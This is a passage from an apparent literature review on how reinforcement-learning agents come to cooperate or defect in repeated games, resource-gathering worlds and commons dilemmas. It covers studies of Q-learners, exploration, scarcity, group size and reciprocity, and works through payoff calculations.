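Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran several kinds of Q-learner against tit for tat and against one another. All of them learned to play optimally against tit for tat, but the optimal reply includes defection when the discount factor γ is below 2/3, so optimal play didn't always mean cooperation. They had more trouble against another learner. The partner kept changing as it learned, and neither agent started with a policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents did best if they remembered more rounds, explored for longer, and kept their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network.

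Gutnisky and Zanutto later made this result sound worse than it was, writing that Q-learning "could not learn to cooperate" with another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites reported that Q-learners had difficulty cooperating and that results differed between designs. Gutnisky and Zanutto replaced Q-learning with a neural network modelled on operant conditioning, in which animals repeat behaviour that brings reward. Their model learned to play against other strategies, and random moves in the game had little effect on it.

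A second line of work goes back to Macy and Flache in 2002. As Gutnisky and Zanutto describe it, they objected that game theorists assume players calculate ahead, when real decision makers mostly look back at what has worked. They proposed simulating such players to see how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. This is harder than determining which equilibria exist, and experimenters face the same question whenever training could end in either defection or cooperation.

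### How Q-learners can get out of defection

Bertrand and colleagues answer this question for one case with a proof. Their two players share a single table of estimates, remember only the previous round, and begin by always defecting. The important condition is that the players start out optimistic, with an estimate for cooperating after mutual defection that is higher than the value of permanent mutual defection. For example, if mutual defection pays 1 per round and the discount factor γ is 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 10, so the starting estimate must be above 10.

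While both players defect, their estimate of the value of defecting falls towards its true value. Eventually it drops below their optimistic, untested estimate for cooperating, and both cooperate in the same round. Their policy is still to defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until continuing to cooperate looks better, and from then on they play Pavlov.

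The first step works because the players share a table. Two separate learners would rarely switch to cooperation in the same round, and whichever cooperated first would get the worst payoff and learn to avoid cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis. The result also requires the starting estimates to fall within certain ranges and the temptation ratio to be below γ. With exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the players will probably reach Pavlov or the alternating policy that precedes it, if the learning and exploration rates are small enough.

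In the accompanying simulations γ was 0.6, and the researchers ran each combination of learning rate and exploration rate 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Lower values of both made cooperation more likely. When agents took the action they rated lower in 20% of rounds, none of the runs ended in cooperation. A neural network that first played 500 iterations against a random opponent, and then played against itself with gradually less exploration, reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. (Bertrand and colleagues call all this collusion, because their interest is in pricing software. Two sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense.)

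There is some evidence that separate learners can manage it too. Barfuss and Meylahn simulated them in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023). They explain that when a learner updates after individual experiences, its estimates fluctuate, as A's and B's did above, and these fluctuations can move a pair out of defection. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the agents cooperated most of the time. They kept switching between strategies but played Pavlov more than any other. This is a weaker form of stability than settling on one policy, and a researcher who looked at a single moment of a run could report either cooperation or its absence.

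*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a map of outcomes from a 2023 study by Ding and colleagues. They fixed two Q-learners' exploration at 1% and varied the learning rate (α) and the discount factor (γ). Cooperation is high where α is small and γ is large, and persists at a low level where both are small. Elsewhere both agents defect. The high-cooperation region again depends on win-stay, lose-shift. Near that region's border with full defection, the two agents earned very unequal amounts, so one may be exploiting the other even where the average is respectable.

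These results depend on payoffs that favor cooperation more than the standard table does. Ding and colleagues used payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, which give a temptation ratio of 0.2. Pavlov is possible with those payoffs when γ is above 0.2, but with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is impossible at any γ. The simulations by Bertrand and colleagues likewise needed a ratio below 0.6. Any report that "Q-learners learn to cooperate" should therefore state the payoffs. An experimenter who wants selfish learners to fail at first, so that a new mechanism has something to fix, can choose harsher payoffs.

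### Two opposite findings about exploration

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, conclude that exploration helps selfish agents to cooperate. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it destroys cooperation. Their set-ups differ in almost every respect:

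| | Geng and colleagues | Weng and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2, each with its own policy | 900 on a lattice, all using one neural network |
| Payoffs | drop to 0 for a time after any defection | fixed |
| Temptation ratio | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 in the main example | 0.99 |
| Value estimates | nearly exact for the current policies | learned from a shared store of past moves |
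| Exploration | constant | falls during training, low in the test |
| Most cooperation | at intermediate exploration | at the lowest exploration |

In the game that Geng and colleagues study, two agents can each give up 1 so that the other gains 5. If either refuses, the environment degrades and both get nothing. In each later step, it recovers with probability 0.05. If both always cooperate, each agent's future is worth 40. A single defection reduces this to about 16, even if both cooperate whenever they get the chance afterwards. So an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates. But if its partner defects, it can't keep the environment healthy alone, and it loses 1 by trying. Agents that start close to mutual defection therefore get stuck there.

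Exploration enters as a bonus for random behaviour, with a strength η. When learning settles, an agent cooperates with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−D/η))

where D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. If cooperating is worse by 1, an agent with η = 0.5 still cooperates 12% of the time, and one with η = 1.5 does so 34% of the time. At the lower setting, the two agents rarely cooperate in the same round, the environment is mostly degraded, and the paper's equations give a resting point at about 13% cooperation. At the higher setting, they coincide often enough for the environment to stay healthy longer. That makes cooperation more valuable, so both cooperate more, and the process continues until they cooperate almost always. At η = 5.5 the agents act so randomly that cooperation ends up at about half, roughly what a coin toss would give.

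The paper also proves that without exploration no mixture of actions can be a stable resting point for these learners. In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins whenever the other loses, patient agents without exploration behaved chaotically and never settled. A small amount of exploration made them converge. This is because exploration makes old preferences, such as a learned preference for defecting, fade over a time of about 1/η unless the favoured action keeps earning more.

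Weng and Lee used a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where each agent played its four neighbours and saw their last moves and its own. A single network with 96 hidden units chose every agent's action and learned from all the agents' experience for 95,000 steps. The researchers then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps. More early exploration and harsher payoffs both reduced cooperation, and both effects held across 30 random seeds, larger grids and several changes to the network and its training.

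They attribute the collapse to sharing. Every agent's random moves disturb its neighbours, and these disturbances all enter one store of experience, from which a single network learns. To check this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The harshest payoffs at which cooperation survived then stopped declining and partly recovered when exploration was high. But at low exploration the separate networks cooperated far less than the shared one, so the researchers had to count cooperation as surviving at 15% for the groups, against 55% for the single network. The test shows that sharing changes the response to exploration, but it hardly supports the view that sharing harms cooperation. The shared network's advantage at low exploration fits the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, in which a shared table lets both players become cooperative together.

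Another experiment by Weng and Lee seems more informative. When agents could observe both the current level of exploration and the stage of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration rose, and even increased slightly. Either signal alone helped less, and less reliably. An agent that sees a neighbour defect early in training, when everyone is acting randomly, should draw a different conclusion from one that sees it at the end, and these signals let the network tell the two apart. This suggests that confusion about noise causes much of the problem.

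Weng and Lee present one check as evidence that cooperation stays low when agents always take their best-rated action. But under their formula, the stated temperature of 1 makes agents act more randomly than in the main tests, which used 0.10. The average gap between the two actions' estimates also shrank towards zero as exploration rose. An agent that rates both actions equally picks at random and cooperates half the time, which is below the 55% cut-off for the single network. Part of what Weng and Lee count as collapse may therefore be indifference instead of a learned preference for defection.

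The difference in payoffs probably explains most of the disagreement. In the game with the degrading environment, chance cooperation by both agents brings a large and lasting gain, so random moves can start to shift the agents towards cooperation. On the grid, the payoffs never change, and a random defection mainly makes neighbours harder to predict. The two papers also test exploration differently. Geng and colleagues keep it switched on and look at where the agents settle, while Weng and Lee vary how much of it there was early in training and test the agents after it has died down. One paper also uses nearly exact value estimates, which exploration can't corrupt, while the other trains its network on the noisy record that exploration produces.

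Neither paper changes these differences one at a time, so the results don't prove which matters most. A good start would be to train separate networks in the degrading environment, and then a shared network on the same payoffs. But in both papers, a high enough level of exploration ruins cooperation, as it did in the simulations with a shared table.

### What each setting does

With two players, agents with a lower learning rate (α) cooperate more, both in the map by Ding and colleagues and in the simulations by Bertrand and colleagues. A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has learned the correct values against a tit-for-tat partner. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 30. Defecting once and then making peace is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30, or 29.3, so cooperation leads by only 0.7. If the partner now defects by accident, cooperating in that round is worth only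 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. With α = 0.1, three such accidents in quick succession push the estimate for cooperating below 29.3, and the agent begins to defect. With α = 0.01, it takes 27 accidents. However, the time that Bertrand and colleagues' learners need to move from one policy to the next grows in proportion to 1/α, so a run that is long enough at α = 0.1 may stop far too early at α = 0.01.

**Studies agree that a higher discount factor favors cooperation, but patience isn't enough.** An agent that ignores the future can't benefit from help that a partner repays later, and Zheng and colleagues report that far-sighted learners also cooperate more in larger groups, including on lattices. But changing the discount factor did not prevent the collapse that Weng and Lee found under strong exploration. Very patient agents also face a harder learning problem. In the tit-for-tat example, raising γ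 from 0.9 to 0.99 increases cooperation's lead from 0.7 to 0.97, but the values themselves rise from 30 to 300, so the agent has to detect a difference of about 0.3% instead of 2.3%. Experiments on resources that can collapse give another reason for foresight.

Studies disagree about how exploration affects cooperation, except at the extreme. Sandholm and Crites found that longer exploration helped, while Geng and colleagues found that an intermediate level worked best. Bertrand and colleagues got more cooperation with less exploration, but their agents began with optimistic estimates, so they tried cooperating even without random moves. Pessimistic starting estimates would have kept the same agents in defection. A baseline should therefore cover several exploration schedules and report the starting values, since a single setting can make selfish learners look either unable to cooperate or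 naturally cooperative.

Researchers agree that agents need some memory but disagree about how much. A learner without memory can't make its help depend on earlier moves, so nothing sustains its cooperation once it discovers that defecting brings a higher reward. Zheng and colleagues add that agents that see only their own last move have too little information, and that too much information can exceed what an agent is able to learn from. Pavlov needs to remember only one round, but the longer histories did better in the 1996 experiments. Each extra round remembered multiplies the number of situations an agent has to learn about by four, from 4 with one round to 1,024 with five.

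## Varying resources and the time horizon

Most of the repeated games in the last section had fixed payoffs. When agents live off food that can run short, the cost of helping depends on how much food there is. Hungry agents have more reason to fight over an apple, but they may also have more to gain from one another's help. Simulations have produced both outcomes, and the results differ mostly because of how scarcity changes c, the cost of a helpful act to the actor, and b, its benefit to the other agent.

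### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two grid worlds in which a pair of Q-learners, with separate small neural networks, each learned only from its own rewards.

In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 each. An eaten apple comes back after a fixed number of steps, however many others remain, so the agents can't ruin the supply by overeating. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hits don't change anyone's score, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers counted frequent shooting as defection. They varied how quickly apples came back and how long a hit agent stayed away. (They call the second setting "conflict-cost", but the cost falls on the victim. For the shooter, a longer removal is a bigger prize.)

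After 40 million training steps, agents shot more often where apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the rate of shooting did change with further learning, it almost always rose.

A small calculation shows why scarcity had this effect. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps, and a hit removes its rival for 100 steps:

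| Apples supplied per 100 steps | Each agent's harvest with both present | Harvest of an agent alone | Shooter's gain | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that doesn't shoot gives up the shooter's gain (c) and spares its rival the loss (b). With 30 apples, c is 0, because neither agent can eat faster once the other has gone. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for the peace they observed where apples were most abundant. As apples become scarcer, c rises and b falls until they are equal, and shooting only transfers apples from one agent to the other. In the last row, though, there are few apples to gain. If aiming used up more than 2 apples' worth of time, shooting would leave an agent worse off, so extreme scarcity could restore the peace lost under moderate scarcity.

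In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. A wolf that touches the prey while the other is far away gets a lone reward. If both are within a certain radius, each gets a larger team reward. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers increased either this radius or the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward. Some pairs met first and then looked for the prey. In others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner.

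Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff tables from policies trained in different versions of the Gathering and Wolfpack worlds. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced both prisoner's dilemmas and games in which either greed or fear, but not both, was a motive for defecting.

### Why more capable agents were both more and less selfish

The researchers then kept the worlds the same and changed the size of the agents' networks. Agents with larger networks shot more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Shooting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, which requires little attention to the rival. Hunting together is harder than hunting alone because an agent has to keep track of its partner. In both worlds, the larger network made it possible to learn the harder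 behaviour, which was selfish in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack.

A payoff table doesn't show this difference because it lists payoffs for agents that can already carry out every policy in it. An experimenter who compares weaker and stronger learners in a single world therefore can't conclude that capability makes agents more or less altruistic. The 2017 networks had two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so the result is also weak evidence about much larger networks.

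Agents defected less in both Gathering and Wolfpack when they were given a larger store of past experience to learn from. In Gathering, this apparently helped them dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and in Wolfpack it gave them more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

More surprisingly, greater patience (a higher discount factor γ) led to more defection in both Gathering and Wolfpack, although it favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, an agent that stops to aim loses apples now and gains apples later, so aggression requires foresight. (Holding fire isn't strictly altruistic, since it doesn't lower the agent's immediate reward.) Suppose aiming means giving up one apple, and removing the rival brings an extra 0.05 apples per step for 100 steps. The extra apples are worth about 3.2 at γ = 0.99 but 0.5 at γ = 0.9, so only the patient agent shoots.

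The Wolfpack result is harder to explain. If a wolf waits 20 steps for its partner, the team reward keeps 82% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 12% at γ = 0.9, so a more patient wolf should be more likely to wait. Leibo and colleagues suggest a reason only for the Gathering result. This is a good reason to test several discount factors in any new environment instead of assuming the direction of the effect.

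### When agents cause the scarcity themselves

The researcher sets the food supply in Gathering, but in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues the supply depends on how many apples the agents leave uneaten. The apples regrow by the same kind of rule as in Harvest, which descends from this game.

A single agent in this game learned to harvest sustainably because it bore all the consequences of overeating. Twelve agents, as described earlier, stripped the map of apples, and their harvest recovered only as they learned to shoot one another out of the game. The shooting began when apples were very scarce, as the results from Gathering would suggest, and gradually spread to situations with more apples. Unlike in Gathering, the conflict also relieved the scarcity.

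Perolat and colleagues examined these incentives with Schelling diagrams that compared agents trained to shoot with agents trained not to. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that didn't shoot lowered the returns of all the others, whether they shot or not. After 3,000 episodes, shooting earned more than not shooting whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to shoot, but the group as a whole earned most when seven agents didn't. A researcher who had labelled shooting "defection" in advance, as in Gathering, would have misread the early stage, when not shooting was the harmful policy.

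On maps with walled regions that had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if all regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. Learning first gave no advantage when the regions had more entrances or the map had no walls.

Later work has revised both 2017 studies. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, small groups preserved their apples, which suggests that depletion also depends on group size and on how training begins. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, points out that a payoff table built from selected policies can show a dilemma where none exists. Suppose that two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can also each walk away and collect a pot of gold worth more than any payoff in the game. Both will take the gold,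 so they have no conflict of interest, but a researcher who sampled only the cooperative and defecting policies would still report a dilemma. In a large world, it may be hard to tell whether a policy like taking the gold exists.

### When scarcity helps cooperators

Requejo and Camacho (2013), in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, reach the opposite result from Gathering's. Their agents don't learn, but inherit fixed strategies. Each agent holds either one unit of food or none, and splits in two when it gains a second. Random deaths keep the population size constant. Defectors that hold food attack others at random, steal any food the victim has, and lose their own unit with probability q. Cooperation here means only that an agent never attacks others to steal their food.

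The outcome depends on β, the number of attacks an armed defector makes in the time it takes the environment to supply an individual with one unit of food. A high β means food is scarce or defectors attack often. When β is low, defectors take over completely. Above a critical value of about 1/q³, cooperators survive alongside defectors but never take over. For q = 0.5, the critical value is 8 by this approximation and 7.58 by the exact equations. For q = 0.2, the approximation gives 125, so when stealing takes few resources, food has to be extremely scarce before cooperators can survive.

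Requejo and Camacho attribute this to the number of defectors able to attack. A defector needs food to attack, and when food is scarce, few defectors have any. At the threshold for q = 0.5, only about a quarter of the population can attack, which is too few to wipe out the cooperators.

Their average payoffs can also be written in terms of b and c. Let r be the probability that a cooperator under attack has any food. The attacker gains r on average and loses q. A cooperator that refrains from attacking therefore gives up c = r − q and saves its would-be victim b = r. If r = 0.9 and q = 0.5, c is 0.4. But wherever the two types coexist, the population adjusts until r roughly equals q, so c falls to about zero while b falls only to about 0.5.

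This resolves much of the disagreement with Gathering. There, scarcity raised c, because removing a rival freed up apples that were worth having. Here, it lowers c, because victims are often empty-handed. It also means that the surviving cooperators are barely altruistic, since by that point they lose almost nothing by not stealing. A self-interested learner faces the same arithmetic and should stop stealing once the average theft costs more than it brings. But learners can switch strategies within a lifetime, which these agents can't, so the threshold itself may not carry over. (Halving the jobs available to language-model agents had mixed effects in *The Energy Society* (2026).)

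How long b lasts also matters. *The Durability of Public Goods* models goods that cooperators produce and that decay over time. If the goods decay faster, less of them remains for everyone, and a game that could sustain cooperation can become a prisoner's dilemma. Making the goods last longer can do the reverse, even if cooperators produce no more of them. An experimenter who varies "abundance" should therefore specify whether food appears more often, lasts longer, or becomes harder to monopolise, because these changes can shift behaviour in different directions.

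### When overuse risks collapse

In the worlds described so far, an agent that gives something up depends on others to make the sacrifice worthwhile. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which the agent can benefit through the environment, because cooperation makes a shared disaster less likely.

Barfuss describes a two-agent version in which each agent can contribute 5 to a pool while the environment is prosperous. The pool grows by 20% and is then split equally. Each agent gets 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −2 and the other gets 3. Each agent that doesn't contribute adds 0.1 to the probability that the environment collapses in that step. After a collapse, both agents get −5 per step, whatever they do, until the environment recovers, which it does with probability 0.01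 per step.

These rules make it possible to calculate how patient the agents have to be. If the other agent always pays, an agent that withholds once expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.2 instead of 1, an immediate gain of 1.2. In return, it accepts an extra 0.1 probability of starting the next step in a degraded environment. If both agents otherwise pay whenever they can, a degraded environment is worth less to each of them than a prosperous one by

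6/(1 − 0.99γ)

The 6 is the difference between earning 1 and earning −5, and 0.99 is the probability that a degraded environment stays degraded for another step. Paying is therefore at least as good as withholding when

0.1 × γ × 6/(1 − 0.99γ) ≥ 1.2

which means that γ must be at least 0.67. Against an agent that never pays, paying costs 1.3 immediately and protects less, because the other agent will probably cause a collapse soon anyway. The same calculation then gives a threshold of 0.91:

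| Discount factor | Best reply to an agent that pays | Best reply to an agent that doesn't | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.67 | don't pay | don't pay | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.91 | pay | don't pay | each pays if it expects the other to |
| above 0.91 | pay | pay | no dilemma |

Each payment is still altruistic, because it lowers the payer's immediate reward by 2 and raises the other agent's by 3. Above 0.91, however, the altruism is repaid whatever the other agent does.

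The agents in this model observe only whether the environment is prosperous, so they can't return favours or punish anyone. Barfuss notes this difference from static games, where cooperation needs reciprocity, in a contribution to *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023). *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* reports the related finding that, in models of evolving strategies, cooperation can evolve when behaviour changes the environment, even if selection would work against it in each state of the environment separately.

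Barfuss ran learning agents in the two-agent game from 250 random starting strategies at each of 31 values of the discount factor γ. As γ rose, the agents switched abruptly from complete defection to complete cooperation. At γ = 0.75, in the middle range of the table, the outcome depended on where they started. When one agent initially cooperated 95% of the time, the pair ended in full cooperation if the other initially cooperated more than about 16.476% of the time, and in full defection if it cooperated less. All 300 starting points in this test led to one of these two outcomes.

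Pairs that started very close to this boundary took about ten times as long to converge as those that started near full cooperation. An experimenter who stops every run after the same length of time might therefore report partial cooperation when the agents were still moving toward one extreme or the other. A few runs from similar starting points could also make cooperation look certain or impossible.

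In another test, Barfuss slowly raised γ from 0.6 to 0.9 and then lowered it again while the agents went on learning and exploring. At the same value of γ, the agents' behaviour could differ depending on whether γ had been rising or falling, so the group's history mattered as well as its current conditions. Testing a change in only one direction could miss this.

These learners are idealised because they update on the average of all possible outcomes, which removes the noise of individual experiences. Real learners would probably have more trouble, since a collapse may come many steps after the action that made it more likely, or may never happen. In other work that Barfuss describes in *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems*, uncertainty about the state of the environment could lead agents to cooperate, but only if all of them were equally uncertain.

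### Larger groups

The risk of collapse gives a pair of agents a strong reason to cooperate because each controls half of that risk, whereas each agent in a group of 100 controls only 1%. Barfuss and colleagues find that, in large groups, the severity of collapse needed to change the type of game approaches a fixed value per agent. That value doesn't depend on how much the pool multiplies contributions, the factor theorists usually consider decisive.

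The rules above give an idea of the scale. If γ is 0.75 and everyone else pays, an agent does best to pay as well only if each step in the degraded environment costs it at least:

| Agents | Required loss per agent per step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 54 |
| 100 | 629 |

The required loss divided by the number of agents is 1.8 for two agents, 5.4 for ten and 6.3 for 100. The required loss therefore rises faster than group size at first, and almost in proportion to it only in large groups. A disaster severe enough to make cooperation worthwhile for two agents may have no effect on ten.

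Group size matters even without a risk of collapse. *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* gives the standard result for a pool that multiplies contributions by r and splits them equally among N agents. An agent that contributes 1 gets r/N back, so if r is 3, it gains 0.5 by contributing in a group of two but loses 0.4 in a group of five and 0.7 in a group of ten. When r exceeds N, contributing is in every agent's own interest, so experimenters testing for altruism in small groups have to check for this.

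### Learning to trade around a campfire

Adding agents can make helping less worthwhile, but keeping a few of them close together can make it more worthwhile. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents collect fruit and greens from patches in the corners of a map. At every step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries, earning a reward of 1 if it eats both foods and 0.1 if it eats only one. It can also put down half a unit of food, which any agent can pick up. The environment has no built-in way to trade, and each agent learns only from its own reward.

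Day and night switch every 24 steps. Agents lose up to 10 points per step in the dark, except near a campfire in the middle of the map. A day is long enough to empty one patch but not to collect both foods, so agents tend to arrive at the fire with only one kind of food and then have nothing to do until morning.

After the agents learned to return to the fire, they spent about 45,000 training iterations eating what they gathered, without trading. They then began to exchange very small amounts, and thousands of iterations later they were swapping about nine units of each food over three nights. In four of five trials, they split into two pairs. Each partner put down half a unit, then moved to the other's square to pick up the food left there.

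An agent that gives away half a unit runs out of food five steps sooner, which leaves it 0.5 worse off in total. Garbus and Pollack estimate that a completed exchange leaves each partner about 4.5 better off. The loss from helping is therefore small relative to the benefit, and the partner reciprocates almost at once. But the exchange is hard to discover, because an agent that puts down food before its partner has learned to respond loses the food.

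The researchers then took control of individual agents and made them cheat. In all four trials, every partner took back its food instead of letting the cheat have it. Outsiders were more successful and managed to steal from seven of the eight pairs. When the researchers kept the usual partners away from the fire, some agents traded almost normally with an unfamiliar one, while others didn't trade at all. The exchange was therefore robust to a selfish partner, but only partly to unfamiliar ones. (In these tests the agents' policies were fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if the agents kept learning.)

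In the fifth trial, one agent regularly left food for another and then traded with a third. When the researchers stopped the first agent from leaving food, the usual recipient interfered with the trade. The apparent gift was therefore given in return for being left alone. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal lets others take food because the food isn't worth defending.

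Five trials at each of three maximum penalties tested the effect of the night. With a penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out after dark to collect both foods themselves and traded little. They lost more points in total to the darkness than agents under the harsher penalty and earned less overall. With no penalty, some agents put down food they would never have eaten, but the others gave almost nothing in return. The givers lost nothing by giving this food away, so these gifts weren't altruistic either.

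This is evidence that a harsher environment can lead to more mutual help and leave the whole group better off. But it doesn't prove that closeness was the cause, because the penalty both kept agents together and discouraged them from collecting both foods alone. Garbus and Pollack mention difficult terrain as another way to discourage this. An experiment could use such terrain to keep the foods apart and compare groups with and without a reason to gather at night.

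Abundance also helped when the agents were already together. In further trials, patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four. Agents with the more plentiful food first gave some away for nothing, and those with the scarcer food then began to offer some in return. In the three trials analysed for each version, the two sides ended up exchanging roughly equal amounts. A surplus reduces c to zero, which makes the first gifts easier, and repeated contact lets the recipients learn to repay them.

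### Conditions and effects

The table sets out the direction of each effect. "Learning" means reinforcement learning, and "evolution" means inherited strategies that spread by reproduction.

| Condition | Effect on cooperation | Type of evidence | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce food, rivals can be removed | less | learning | Leibo and colleagues |
| Scarce food, stealing is costly | cooperators survive, at almost no cost to themselves | evolution | Requejo and Camacho |
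| One food more plentiful, agents kept together | free gifts at first, then exchange | learning | Garbus and Pollack |
| Regrowth depends on what agents leave | depletion, then recovery through conflict | learning | Perolat and colleagues |
| Shared goods last longer | more | mathematical model | *The Durability of Public Goods* |
| Overuse risks collapse, patient agents | more, with an abrupt switch | idealised learning | Barfuss |
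| Aggression pays off later, patient agents | less | learning | Leibo and colleagues |
| Harsh nights keep agents together and make foraging alone costly | more exchange | learning, five trials per setting | Garbus and Pollack |
| More agents harvesting a commons | less | learning | Willis and colleagues |
| More agents sharing the risk of collapse | less, unless collapse is worse for each agent | mathematical model | Barfuss and colleagues |

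## Letting agents remember and answer one another

The food supply determines how much an agent loses by helping and how much the recipient gains. An experimenter can leave both unchanged and instead let agents remember how a partner behaved and treat it accordingly. A helper may then recover its loss, because helping brings it more help in return. The 1998 claim that selfishly trained agents can learn stable altruism relies on this mechanism.

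### The claim of 1998

Sen (1996) had already pointed out in *Reciprocity* that the designer of an open system can't assume every agent will work for the group, so Sen looked for strategies and conditions under which self-interested agents would cooperate. Zamora, Millan and Murciano (1997) presented *Learning and stabilization of altruistic behaviors in multi-agent systems* at a robotics symposium a year before the journal paper.

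According to the abstract of the 1998 paper, each agent had a behaviour-based architecture (a controller made up of simple routines) and received a reinforcement signal that measured only its own performance. Zamora and colleagues proposed reciprocal altruism as the general strategy, and the agents learned which form of cooperation suited each environment. Altruists came to help only one another, so selfish agents couldn't exploit them, as long as the future benefits of helping outweighed what the helper gave up at the time. The group performed optimally or nearly so, even in unknown, changing environments.

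These results bear on two of the four tests of stability, those with a selfish newcomer and a changed environment. The abstract mentions no test with unfamiliar partners and gives no payoffs or rates of helping. It is also unclear from the abstract how much the agents had to discover. If the designers built reciprocity into the agents, the agents only had to learn to tune it, which is much easier than discovering it from scratch.

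A short calculation shows why altruists have to be selective, and how much future they need. Take the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, and let each pair meet for m rounds. A share f of the population plays tit for tat and the rest never give. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each per round. Against a selfish partner, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and then stops giving. If nobody discounts the future, tit for tat earns more than selfishness when

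f > c/((b − c)(m − 1))

With ten rounds per pair, f only has to exceed 1/18, but with two rounds it has to exceed 1/2. With a single round, no share is large enough. If the altruists gave to everyone instead, each would earn 10 less over ten rounds than a selfish agent in the same population, however many altruists there were.

### What an agent needs in order to reciprocate

The calculation assumes that agents recognise their partners. Suppose the ten members of a group can't tell one another apart, and each passes on any help it receives to whichever member it meets next. The original helper is that member only one time in nine, so a gift that cost 1 brings a direct return of 3/9 on average. (Reputation can replace personal experience where agents know what a stranger has done to others.)

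Agents also need memory. Tit for tat uses only the previous round, but to learn that it is worth playing, an agent has to remember how well it paid over more than one round. Most models in which reciprocity spreads by imitation assume that individuals know each other's exact average payoff over many rounds and partners. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) drops this assumption and finds that very little payoff information may be enough. The individuals in that model copy one another, though, while a reinforcement learner has only its own experience to learn from.

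Agents must value future rewards enough for reciprocity to sustain cooperation. For tit for tat with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a discount factor (γ) of at least 2/3. A single mistake can end cooperation even between patient agents with good memories.

### How a mistake starts a feud

In the example below, two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Agent A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with A's move and reward first:

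| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Rewards | Two forgiving players | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D (mistake), C | 5, 0 | D (mistake), C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C (forgives), C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 6 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |

In round 3, B retaliates for A's mistake, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then retaliates for B's retaliation, and so on. Only another mistake can end the feud. If the agent due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the agent due to cooperate defects, both go on defecting. When both agents are equally prone to mistakes, in the long run they spend a quarter of all rounds in mutual cooperation, half in feuds and a quarter in mutual defection. They average 2.25 a round, the same as if they chose every move by coin toss.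 Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer but don't change this average.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this deadlock and two common remedies. Generous tit for tat, which the forgiving players in the table use, sometimes cooperates even after the partner has defected. If it forgives with probability 1/4, a feud lasts three retaliations on average. With mistakes in 1% of moves, two such players cooperate about 96% of the time and earn 2.96 a round. Tit for two tats, the other remedy, defects only after two defections in a row, so it would have ignored A's mistake. But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a defection, and earns 4 a round on average while the tit-for-two-tats player earns 1.5.

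Generosity has a limit too. Against a partner that forgives with probability g, a defection brings 2 extra points now and costs 3(1 − g) on average in the next round. Cooperation therefore remains the better choice only if

g ≤ 1 − 2/(3γ)

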